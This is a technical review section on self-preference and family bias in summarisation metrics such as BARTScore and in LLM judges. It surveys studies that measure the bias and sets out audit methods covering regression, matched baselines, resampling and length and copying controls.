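### What the human ratings can settle

Liu, Moosavi and Lin looked for the same bias in two collections of summaries with human ratings. They used the summaries by BART, T5 and GPT-2 from SummEval. They also used 100 summaries by BART and 100 by GPT-3 from RoSE, a 2022 benchmark in which people check how many of the reference's individual facts a summary conveys.

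The pattern was roughly the same as before. BART and GPT evaluators both gave high scores to BART's summaries, and T5 evaluators gave high scores to T5's, although on SummEval only some of the T5 evaluators favoured T5.

SummEval's experts gave BART an average of 4.57 out of 5 across the four qualities, compared with 4.52 for T5 and 3.57 for GPT-2. On RoSE, BART's summaries conveyed 37% of the facts on average and GPT-3's conveyed 27%. So people rated BART highest in both collections. Ranking BART first is therefore correct, and neither collection could have shown BARTScore ranking it too high.

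The ratings also don't prove that GPT evaluators were wrong to score BART highly. On SummEval, people clearly rated BART above GPT-2. The result for GPT-3 is less certain, because RoSE gives higher scores to summaries that convey the same facts as the reference. Goyal and colleagues found that readers can prefer GPT-3's summaries even when they are less similar to the references.

BART and T5 are close enough in quality to test whether BARTScore inflates BART's scores. They differ by only 0.01 on factual consistency, so any sizeable gap in BARTScore would be hard to justify. But the rescaled scores don't show how large the gap was in log-probability, and the comparison covers only one system from each family.

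On SummEval, no BART evaluator had a correlation above 0.255 with human ratings of consistency, while the best T5 evaluators reached about 0.55. Liu, Moosavi and Lin suggest that inflated scores for a model's own summaries may contribute to low correlations. This is possible, but T5 evaluators also favoured their own family's summaries, and the best of them still had much higher correlations than any BART evaluator.

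A metric can agree well with human ratings and still be biased towards its own model's summaries. In the 2023 version of the study, which averaged coherence and consistency, the best evaluator on SummEval was T5-small fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, with a Spearman correlation of 0.448. In the test by He and colleagues, a model of the same size with the same kind of fine-tuning had the largest self-bias, scoring its own summaries 0.13 above those of the next system.

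These correlations also don't show that T5 is a better evaluator than BART in general. The test had only three systems, and GPT-2 was much worse than the other two, so an evaluator can get a good correlation largely by giving GPT-2 low scores. Yuan and colleagues found a higher correlation for BARTScore, 0.382, on all 16 SummEval systems. On RoSE, where the evaluators used references, the 2023 version reports the highest correlation for BART-base fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, at 0.488, compared with about 0.39 for plain T5. The researchers consider the human-rated sample too limited to identify the best evaluator.

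The study is good evidence that likelihood metrics inflate the scores of their own checkpoint. The evidence for the rest of the BART family is weaker because of the length effect. The study does not show how often the inflation causes a ranking error, since that would require systems that people rate above BART but BARTScore ranks below it.

### Later tests

Most later work on this question has moved from likelihood metrics to LLM judges. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on common mistakes in evaluating with language models, recommends measuring the bias with the approach of Liu, Moosavi and Lin. Researchers would record which model is inside each system and each evaluator, then count how often an evaluator favours systems built on its own model. This count has the same weakness as the heatmaps, since an evaluator may also favour a system because it is better.

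*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines an LLM judge's bias as the average strength of its preference for its own answers minus the share of cases in which those answers are better. The subtraction is meant to avoid counting deserved wins as bias.

The same idea would work for BARTScore. If BARTScore placed BART's summary above a rival's in 70% of cases, but people found BART's more consistent in only 60%, the bias would be 10 percentage points. None of the three experiments on BARTScore calculated this. SummEval's ratings could provide a first estimate, but so many of its summaries are rated almost perfectly consistent that a large share of the pairs would be ties.

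## Whether LLM judges favour their own family

BART is no longer a leading summariser. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people check summaries of 150 English documents for factual errors. BART-large scored 77.6 out of 100 for faithfulness, while six large language models scored between 83.5 and 89.4. Large language models now write most machine-generated summaries, and researchers often use them to evaluate summaries too.

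BARTScore's self-bias follows from its formula. An LLM judge gives a verdict instead, so its method doesn't guarantee a self-bias, and experiments are needed to find out whether it has one.

### How a judge produces a score

G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early LLM judge. Its prompt describes the task and one quality to assess, such as consistency. GPT-4 writes out the evaluation steps, then reads the source and the summary and gives a score.

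A judge's most likely answer is often the same for many summaries, so researchers sometimes use the probabilities of all the possible answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and computed

$$\text{rating} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \cdot p(k)$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability that the judge outputs the number *k*. G-Eval uses the same kind of average. If a judge gives 5 a probability of 0.5, 4 a probability of 0.3, 3 a probability of 0.15 and 2 a probability of 0.05, the rating is 4.25. These are token probabilities, as in BARTScore, but they belong to the verdict and not to the words of the summary. An unusual but accurate wording therefore need not lower the rating.

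Other prompts have the judge choose the better of two summaries or answer a series of yes-or-no questions about one. When a judge compares two summaries, its answer can depend on their order. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging removes the advantage of being listed first, but a judge that nearly always picks the first summary still provides very little information.

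### Recognising one's own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues had the same three models summarise 1,000 articles from each of XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other two and with the human references, without being told who wrote which. All three favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was human-written.

They argue that the judges' confidence figures show self-bias even without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7. If GPT-3.5 agreed, its average confidence in its own summaries would be 0.3, and the two figures would add up to 1. In the experiment, the figures for each pair of judges added up to more than 1.

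But a weak judge can produce the same result without any bias. If GPT-4's summaries are better 70% of the time and GPT-4 always picks the better one, its figure is 0.7. If GPT-3.5 can't distinguish them and picks at random, its figure is 0.5, and the sum is 1.2. GPT-3.5 reversed more than half of its verdicts when the order of the summaries changed, so it probably often picked at random.

The study's main question was whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 picked out its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After fine-tuning on pairs from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90%. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference increased nearly linearly with the ability to recognise their own text. The researchers also checked that fine-tuning had not made the models write better summaries, which would have justified the preference.

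This correlation is suggestive, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. The recognition and preference tasks both asked the model to choose between two summaries, so a model trained to pick its own in one task may simply do the same in the other. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, also followed the same trend. This could reflect a real link between the two abilities or a general change in how confidently the models choose an option.

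### Favouring predictable text

A judge might also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked at pairs of responses that people had already compared. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses, and counted how often the judge and the human raters chose each one. Perplexity is lower for text that a model can predict more easily.

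Nearly all the LLM judges chose the more predictable response more often, and their choices depended on predictability more than people's did. Models also tend to find their own output predictable. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that the judges' preference may depend on how predictable a response is to them rather than on whether they wrote it.

If LLM judges favour text they find predictable, some of the bias built into likelihood metrics carries over to them, although they never output the summary's probability. A judge would then favour any model, related or not, whose text it finds predictable. Predictable text may also be better text, so the comparison with human ratings matters. That comparison doesn't completely settle the question, because a judge could detect real qualities that go with predictability and that the human raters missed.

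### Separating bias from quality

A judge's high scores for its own summaries show bias only if the summaries don't deserve them. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with "gold" judgments, which stand in for true quality. This accounts for quality, but a judge that overrates every model's responses would also appear to favour itself.

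Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with both problems in one regression:

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{family}] + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

Here $\tilde{S}$ is the score that judge *j* gives a text and *S* is the human score. The term $\delta_j$ captures how high the judge's scores are in general, $\beta_j$ captures how closely they follow the human scores, and $\eta_d$ captures the quality being rated. α is a constant and ε is random error. The indicator [own] is 1 if the judge wrote the text, and [family] is 1 if another model in its family wrote it. Each is otherwise 0. So $\gamma_j$ is the self-bias and $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is the family bias. In one of the paper's simulated examples, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. A text that people rate 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote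 it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

The study applied this method to nine models. Each model answered 596 prompts, 200 of which asked for summaries of XSum or CNN/DailyMail articles, and judged all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated every answer. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than their quality warranted, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

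The effects were small, but nearly all the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The self-bias was about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could easily determine which of them ranks first.

Most judges showed less self-bias on summaries than on open-ended questions. Some of the most extreme results were for faithfulness, which here means factual consistency. Mistral Large favoured itself more on faithfulness than on other qualities, and Llama 3 8B's bias against itself was also much larger there.

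The human scores are the weakest part of the method. Krippendorff's alpha for faithfulness was only 0.15, though all three annotators gave the same rating 83% of the time because most answers were rated highly. If the judge detects a real difference in quality that the human scores only partly reflect, the regression attributes the rest to bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores from language models outside the families being tested and got similar results, so noisy human ratings are probably not the whole explanation. Controlling for length also hardly changed the estimates.

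Min and colleagues used a simpler measure on summaries alone. They took each judge's average score for its own summaries and subtracted the average score three other judges gave them. The scores combined faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries, and Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own.

Comparing judges' scores for the same summaries controls for the quality of the summaries but not for how generous each judge is. If Claude scored every system five points higher than the other judges did, this measure would show a self-bias of five points. Subtracting the difference between Claude's scores and the other judges' scores for other models' summaries would correct this. Still, a Llama model marked its own summaries down in both studies, so not all language models favour themselves.

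### Votes for equally poor answers

A judge's uncertainty can also look like bias. If a judge has no preference for its own work but can't tell which of two summaries is better, it will choose its own about half the time. Researchers who look only at cases where its own summary is worse will therefore find that it wrongly chose that summary in about half of them.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg and colleagues correct for this with a matched baseline:

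1. They find cases where the judge's own answer is worse than a competitor's.
2. They find another model whose answer to the same prompt is also worse than that competitor's.
3. They have the judge compare each of the two poor answers with the competitor's answer.
4. They subtract the probability of a vote for the other model's poor answer from the probability of a vote for the judge's own.

A judge that guesses is equally likely to pick either poor answer, so the difference is zero. Only extra votes for the judge's own answer count as self-bias.

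They applied this baseline to four earlier studies and found that most of the measured self-preference disappeared. The paper's introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of it to the judge's uncertainty, and its conclusion gives the matching figure of 10.4% above the baseline. The abstract could be read as meaning the opposite, that the results which remain significant cover 89.6% of the self-preference. The detailed results support the introduction, with an average reduction of almost exactly 89.6% across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset that don't involve news summaries.

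The abstract's other figure, 51%, is the share of earlier results that remain statistically significant, not the share of the bias that remains. The reduction in bias is also an average, and judges differ widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, so a bias of 23 percentage points remained after the correction.

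No self-bias remained for news summaries. The table shows how likely the GPT judges were to vote for the worse of two summaries. The fourth column is calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Articles | Vote for its own worse summary | Vote for another model's worse summary | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail (59 cases) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail (114 cases) | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |
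| GPT-4 | XSum (104 cases) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSum (173 cases) | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 |

The judges' votes for their own worse summaries are all close to 50%, as guessing would produce. But guessing doesn't explain why they chose other models' worse summaries about two-thirds of the time. The most likely reason is that the summaries were imperfectly matched, because both had to lose to the same competitor, but one could lose narrowly and the other badly. The other models included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are newer than GPT-4 and may have written better summaries.

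The standard of quality is also open to question, because GPT-5 decided which summary was worse and comes from the same developer as both judges. If it favoured GPT summaries, the cases it counted as losses would be unusually clear failures by GPT models, making self-bias harder to detect. The result is therefore strong evidence that earlier studies overestimated self-bias in summarisation, but weaker evidence that GPT judges mark down their own summaries.

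### Tests with a known right answer

Researchers can avoid disputes over quality by choosing tasks that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about each other's output. For the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, each question was whether a piece of code would pass a particular test, and running the code showed the correct answer.

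A judge's self-bias ratio is the rate at which it marked failed tests as passed for its own code, divided by its average rate for code from unrelated families. A ratio of 1 means no self-bias. The same calculation was used for code by other models in the judge's family, and for answers in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations where a majority vote of five judges was treated as the right answer.

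| Judge | LiveCodeBench, own output | LiveCodeBench, family | HealthBench, own output | HealthBench, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

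GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming given that it judged 97% of all tests correctly. Wrongly passing 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would give the same ratio. A strong coding model's mistakes are also harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that both GPT-5 and one competitor had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the competitor. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect in code, but probably not all of it.

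On HealthBench the bias was smaller but could still affect a ranking. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points too high on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for how highly it scored all the models. This may be an underestimate, since GPT-oss-120B was one of the five judges that set the standard.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, self-bias was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers than when they rated one or answered yes-or-no questions. More reasoning did not reduce self-bias. GPT-5's ratio was 1.60 at the highest reasoning setting and 1.47 at the default, though both estimates were very imprecise.

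### Which explanation fits best

Predictability can't explain all of the bias on coding tasks. Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs by how predictable they were to each of nine open-weight judges. If predictability were the only cause, a judge should treat its own output the same as equally predictable output from other families. But among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48.

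On HealthBench, the corresponding ratio was 1.03. This is weak evidence about the role of predictability, because the nine judges' ratios average about 1 on that benchmark even without the control. Predictability could still account for much of the bias in ordinary prose, including summaries.

Recognition did better in the same tests. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it correctly identified and 0.72 for those it missed. However, a judge may be more likely to claim an output that looks good to it, in which case approval would lead to "recognition".

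Labels provide cleaner evidence because researchers can change them without changing the text. Panickssery and colleagues told the judges which model had written each summary and then swapped the names. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap made no clear difference.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 sets of 20 story elements, chosen from a fixed list of 200. All ten then rated all 300 sets on a seven-point scale. Because the sentences came from the list, their wording could not reveal which model had chosen them, but a simple program could still identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

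Without labels, self-bias fell to 0.003 points once the researchers accounted for the sets' quality and the judges' generosity and left out two judges that hardly told the sets apart. Those two put at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion on two neighbouring scores. When the researchers labelled sets as the judge's "own selection", the average score was about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 when they labelled them as the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own selection" label.

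A belief about authorship can therefore change a score by itself. The models' choices were distinctive but did not produce a bias on their own, so wording is a more plausible source of the self-bias in unlabelled text, whether the judge recognises the wording or merely finds it predictable. Choosing story elements is quite different from summarising, so the same test with real summaries could turn out differently.

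Family bias could help distinguish between the two remaining explanations. A judge that favours predictable text should also favour text from related models, but a judge that favours only text it recognises as its own should do so only when it mistakes their text for its own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family bias in the GPT and Claude judges, which somewhat supports the predictability explanation. The high family ratio for GPT-oss-120B on LiveCodeBench is weaker evidence, because its only relative in the test was GPT-5, whose mistakes are especially hard to catch.

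Family boundaries are also less clear for these models than for BART and T5. Pombal and colleagues note that most current models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on each other's output. A judge may therefore be related to the system it scores even if different companies developed them. All four studies that tested summaries used judges from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the bias in current judges is unknown.

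## Checking an evaluation for family bias and reporting it

Anyone who ranks summarisers with BARTScore can check whether the ranking favours models related to BART. They can score the same summaries with evaluators from two model families, and see whether each evaluator gives its own family a larger lead than the other evaluator gives it.

1. List what each generator shares with each evaluator, such as a checkpoint, a family or fine-tuning data. Note the decoding method too, and whether anyone used a metric to train or select the system.
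2. Score every summary with evaluators from at least two families, in the same direction and with the same input length.
3. Standardise each evaluator's scores, because raw log-probabilities from different models aren't comparable.
4. Compare the gaps between systems across evaluators.
5. Check whether length, copying or predictable wording explains the result.
6. Collect human consistency labels for a random subset of the documents.
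7. Resample the documents to estimate the uncertainty.

The evaluators should be fine-tuned on the same data, or a difference in training could be mistaken for a difference in family. The generators should include relatives of the evaluators as well as the evaluators' own checkpoints. Based on the raw scores that He and colleagues published, a test of only the evaluators' own checkpoints would overstate the family effect by a factor of about six.

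Standardising the scores means subtracting the evaluator's average over all the summaries and dividing by the standard deviation. A single very poor system can distort this, just as it distorts rescaling, so it is safer to compute the standard deviation within each system and average the results.

### A worked example

Suppose the standardised averages for two systems are as follows. The figures are invented.

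| Evaluator | BART's summaries | T5's summaries | BART's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| T5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The difference between the two leads is 0.40 − (−0.20) = 0.60. A real difference in quality that both evaluators reward equally would cancel out, so 0.60 measures the evaluators' combined lean towards their own families.

The BART evaluator puts BART's summaries ahead by 0.40, and the T5 evaluator puts T5's ahead by 0.20. This 0.60 gap doesn't show how much bias each evaluator contributes. If BART's summaries really are 0.40 better, the BART evaluator is unbiased and the whole gap comes from the T5 evaluator. Human labels can separate the two biases. If people put BART ahead by 0.10, the BART evaluator overstates BART's lead by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The T5 evaluator also favours its own family by 0.30, because it puts T5 ahead by 0.20 when T5 should be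 behind by 0.10.

These two figures assume that an unbiased evaluator's scores would show the full human gap, but if the scores are noisy, they would show a smaller one. If an evaluator's scores correlate with the human labels at 0.4, a human gap of 0.10 predicts a gap of only 0.04 in its scores. The estimated biases are then 0.36 for BART and 0.24 for T5, still 0.60 in total. The regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues use for LLM judges accounts for this by fitting a separate slope for each evaluator, and it suits a comparison with many systems.

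Even with human labels, the example doesn't prove family bias, because every gap in it could arise without favouritism if the evaluators weigh different kinds of error differently. Suppose BART's summaries are 0.5 ahead on names and dates, and T5's are 0.5 ahead on how events relate to each other. An evaluator that gives 90% of its weight to names and dates will put BART ahead by 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. One that gives them 30% will put T5 ahead by 0.20, and people who give them 60% will put BART ahead by 0.10.

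Testing both evaluators on the same deliberately damaged summaries would help tell these explanations apart. If each type of damage, such as swapping a name or reversing a cause and its effect, lowers the score by the same number of standard units under both evaluators, different weights become a less likely explanation. As another safeguard for LLM judges, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* proposes comparing a judge's votes for its own poor answers with its votes for equally poor answers by other models.

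### Getting more from a few human labels

Human labels for every document are usually too expensive. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine labels on some documents with metric scores on all of them. Let $Y_1 - Y_2$ be the difference between two systems' human scores on a document and $F_1 - F_2$ the difference between their metric scores. With *L* labelled and *U* unlabelled documents, their estimate of the true human gap is

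$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}(F_1 - F_2) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big[(Y_1 - Y_2) - \lambda(F_1 - F_2)\big]$$

where λ controls how much the metric contributes. Suppose BARTScore puts BART ahead by 0.40 on 900 unlabelled documents and by 0.38 on 100 labelled ones, where people put it ahead by 0.10. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.19 = 0.11. If BARTScore had given every BART summary an undeserved 0.30, removing that bonus would change the sum to 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.04, which is also 0.11. The bonus cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

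This makes it a very good method for a metric with a suspected family bias, provided the labelled documents are a random sample. But it saves few labels unless the metric is good. When unlabelled documents far outnumber labelled ones, the share of labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences. A correlation of 0.4 saves 16%, so 84 labelled documents would give the same precision as 100 without the metric. Gao and colleagues tested the method on translation, not summaries.

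An evaluation of more than two systems should correct scores separately for systems in the evaluator's model family and for all other systems. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend this split for LLM judges because the two groups need different corrections.

### Resampling by document

A difference of 0.60 could still be luck. To check, evaluators can draw as many documents as the test set contains, with replacement, and recompute the whole comparison. After 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the results give a confidence interval. All of a document's summaries and their scores must stay together in each draw, because a difficult article tends to lower every system's score, and treating the summaries as independent would get the uncertainty wrong.

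Suppose the difference between the two leads has a standard deviation of 1.5 across documents. With 100 documents, the standard error is 0.15 and the interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.89. With 25 documents, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 1.19, which is too wide to be much use for judging the size of the bias.

The gap in human scores is also uncertain. If the difference in human scores has a standard deviation of 1, 100 labelled documents give an interval of about −0.10 to 0.30 around the gap of 0.10, so the bias of 0.30 in each evaluator is only a rough estimate. Resampling documents also can't show whether the result holds for other BART or T5 models. That requires testing more models.

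### Length

As the results of Liu, Moosavi and Lin suggest, a preference for long summaries can look like family bias.

Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, show one way to separate the effect of length from that of quality. They studied 14 metrics, including ROUGE and BERTScore but not BARTScore, on summaries by BART, T5 and Longformer. They grouped the samples by article length and reference length, then shuffled the summaries so that each metric compared a summary with the reference for an unrelated article. If longer summaries still score higher after shuffling, the reason can't be that they cover their own articles better.

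On CNN/DailyMail, a ten-percentile increase in summary length raised ROUGE-1 by 0.72 points out of 100 before shuffling and by 0.46 afterwards, so more than half of the effect was unrelated to how well the summary matched its article. The same increase in length raised BERTScore by 0.27 before shuffling and lowered it by 0.42 afterwards.

The same shuffle could test a BART evaluator for family bias. If BART's summaries still score higher when every summary is paired with the wrong article, length or wording must be the reason, because none of the articles supports its summary. If they no longer score higher, family bias is still possible, because the evaluator may also favour BART's relatives for picking the same details from an article, and shuffling hides that.

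The simplest way to control for length is to compare summaries of similar length. With enough data, the regression can include length instead. Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured each text's length relative to the other answers to the same prompt. Their judges rated longer texts higher, but this effect effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores. The researchers warn that if judges prefer longer texts and people don't, the estimate of self-bias could still be distorted.

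Guo and Vosoughi also tried correcting the scores by predicting what a summary would have scored at the length of its reference and removing part of the difference. Removing a quarter of the difference raised the Kendall correlation with a human ranking of 14 systems by about 0.1, averaged over the metrics. That ranking was for coherence, so the correction still needs testing on factual consistency.

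### Copying from the source

If BART's summaries copy more than T5's, a BART evaluator may put them ahead for that reason alone.

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) measured copying in two ways. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the article, and density is the average length of the passages taken from it. They compared density with two trained checkers, FactCC and DAE, on SummEval. DAE checks whether the source supports the grammatical links between words in the summary.

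FactCC correlated more strongly with density (0.59) than with human consistency scores (0.36), as did DAE (0.76 and 0.38). This seriously affected rankings. The "abstractive faithful" group in the table contains systems with a consistency score above 4.5 and a density below 30, the range of the best abstractive summarisers at the time.

| Measure | Pairs in the right order, all systems | Pairs in the right order, abstractive faithful systems |
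|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Both checkers did worse than guessing on the systems that researchers most wanted to compare. In the last row, Durmus and colleagues trained a checker on FactCC's artificial data and penalised it if its internal representation revealed the density. Training the model to ignore copying in this way raised the share of difficult pairs it ordered correctly from 27.7% to 59.2%, which is still not very good.

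BARTScore wasn't part of this study, but its scores for complete copies of articles suggest a similar problem. An audit should report each system's density and repeat the comparison on summaries with similar density. That comparison can overcorrect, because copying does prevent errors. A regression that includes both density and human consistency scores is better, since it shows whether the metric scores copied text higher than its accuracy justifies.

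### Predictable wording

Some summaries use more conventional language, which almost any language model can predict easily. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how much this affects LLM judges. For each text, they calculated its log-probability given the input and the judge's score minus the human score. Their BiasScore is the Spearman correlation between these two values across texts. A positive BiasScore means that the judge overrates predictable text.

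The study tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B as judges of two tasks, turning structured data into sentences and correcting grammar. GPT-3.5 had BiasScores of 0.38 and 0.43 on the two tasks, and Llama 2 had 0.17 and 0.21. GPT-3.5's probabilities weren't available, so its scores use Llama 2's. On the first task, both judges had a larger bias when rating relevance than when rating fluency. This makes sense because predictable text is often fluent but needn't be relevant.

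Showing the judges eight heavily biased examples with the correct human scores reduced Llama 2's bias on the first task from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's only from 0.38 to 0.32. Ohi and colleagues didn't test summaries, which would take up a lot of space in the prompt. They suggest that likelihood bias might explain why judges favour their own answers, but leave this for future work.

The BiasScore is hard to interpret for BARTScore, because BARTScore is itself a log-probability. Suppose BARTScore and the human scores both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their Pearson correlation is *r*. The correlation between BARTScore and its excess over the human scores is then

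$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

With *r* = 0.38, this is 0.56, and it reaches zero only if BARTScore agrees perfectly with people. A high BiasScore for BARTScore may therefore reflect little more than the metric's imperfect agreement with people.

The control for how conventional a summary is in general should be its probability under a model from a third family, such as GPT-2, rather than under BART itself. A family bias would work through BART's own probability, so controlling for that would remove the effect being tested. If BART's lead under the BART evaluator disappears after the GPT-2 control, its summaries were probably just more conventional. If the lead remains, it is more specific to BART.

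### Does an evaluator from another family solve the problem?

Replacing BART with T5 would give T5's summaries the advantage instead, so the evaluator should be unrelated to every candidate. Even then, metrics with similar training can share a bias. Pombal and colleagues found that selecting translations with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less than selecting them with COMET did. The two metrics' scores for individual translations correlated at 0.75.

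For BARTScore, this is a reason to prefer an evaluator that differs from it in training data and method as well as model family. An entailment checker differs in these ways, but Durmus and colleagues' results show that it may have its own bias towards copied text.

### Does combining several metrics help?

In the worked example, averaging the two evaluators gives BART 0.35 and T5 0.25, a gap of 0.10 that matches the human gap. This works only because the two biases are equal and each system shares a family with one of the evaluators. If a PEGASUS system were added, it would get no family bonus from either evaluator, while BART and T5 would each keep half of theirs, or 0.15. A panel therefore has to cover all the candidates' families equally or none of them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel from several families when no human labels are available, which is sensible as long as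 it isn't treated as a full correction.

Tests on translation give mixed results. Pombal and colleagues compared Tower, which had used COMET to select its translations, with its competitors. An average of several other metrics agreed with human rankings no better than COMET did (0.820 compared with 0.828). Their correction, MintAdjust, uses other metrics to predict COMET scores for Tower, with a model trained only on translations that COMET had not influenced. It matched COMET at 0.828 and was slightly ahead among only the strongest systems (0.685 compared with 0.678).

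The choice of metrics mattered more. MintAdjust reached 0.851 with only reference-based metrics as inputs. The same approach could use how other metrics relate to BARTScore on unrelated systems to predict the BARTScore that BART's summaries would get without a family bonus, though nobody seems to have tried this on summaries.

Combining metrics, for example by averaging them, can't remove a weakness that all of them share. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added a random sentence from the source to summaries with errors. The added sentence didn't correct the errors, but it raised the scores from SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and the T5-based checker UniEval, often by as much as correcting the error did.

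A GPT-4o-mini judge was much more robust, but it sometimes relied on prior knowledge. When sources were altered to contradict real facts, it gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary sources. It could still be useful in a panel, because its mistakes seem to differ from those of the other members.

### ContrastScore

Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025), in *ContrastScore*, try to reduce the biases of likelihood metrics by setting a strong model, the "expert", against a weaker one, the "amateur". If $p^t_{\text{EXP}}$ and $p^t_{\text{AMA}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token *t*, then

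$$\text{ContrastScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m}\log\big|\,p^t_{\text{EXP}} - \gamma\, p^t_{\text{AMA}}\big|$$

They set γ, the weight on the amateur's probability, to 0.1. Suppose the expert assigns "Monday" a probability of 0.5 and the false "Friday" 0.02, while the amateur assigns them 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting a tenth of the amateur's probability from the expert's leaves 0.46 for "Monday" and 0.01 for "Friday". The gap between the logarithms of these values is 3.83, compared with 3.22 for the expert alone. The gap widens because the amateur's probability for "Friday" is high relative to the expert's.

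The absolute value can make a false word score better than it would under the expert alone. This would happen if the amateur gave "Friday" a probability of 0.6, because the difference would then be 0.04. The same effect can also help a correct word. In one translation, the expert gave "logo" a probability of only 0.0005, but the amateur gave it 0.066, which was enough to move the best translation into first place.

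The table shows results on SummEval, with all scores computed from the source. Length bias is the Spearman correlation between a summary's score and its length, and likelihood bias is the BiasScore.

| Evaluator | Correlation with human consistency scores (Pearson) | Likelihood bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B alone | 0.588 | 0.381 | 0.344 |
| Average of Llama 8B and 3B | 0.587 | 0.359 | 0.301 |
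| ContrastScore, Llama 8B and 3B | 0.587 | 0.240 | 0.201 |
| Qwen 7B alone | 0.560 | 0.398 | 0.408 |
| Average of Qwen 7B and 3B | 0.584 | 0.369 | 0.403 |
| ContrastScore, Qwen 7B and 3B | 0.606 | 0.329 | 0.329 |

ContrastScore reduced both biases in both model families more than simple averaging did. Its effect on factual consistency was weaker. On that measure, agreement with human ratings improved for Qwen but not for Llama, whose overall gain came mostly from coherence.

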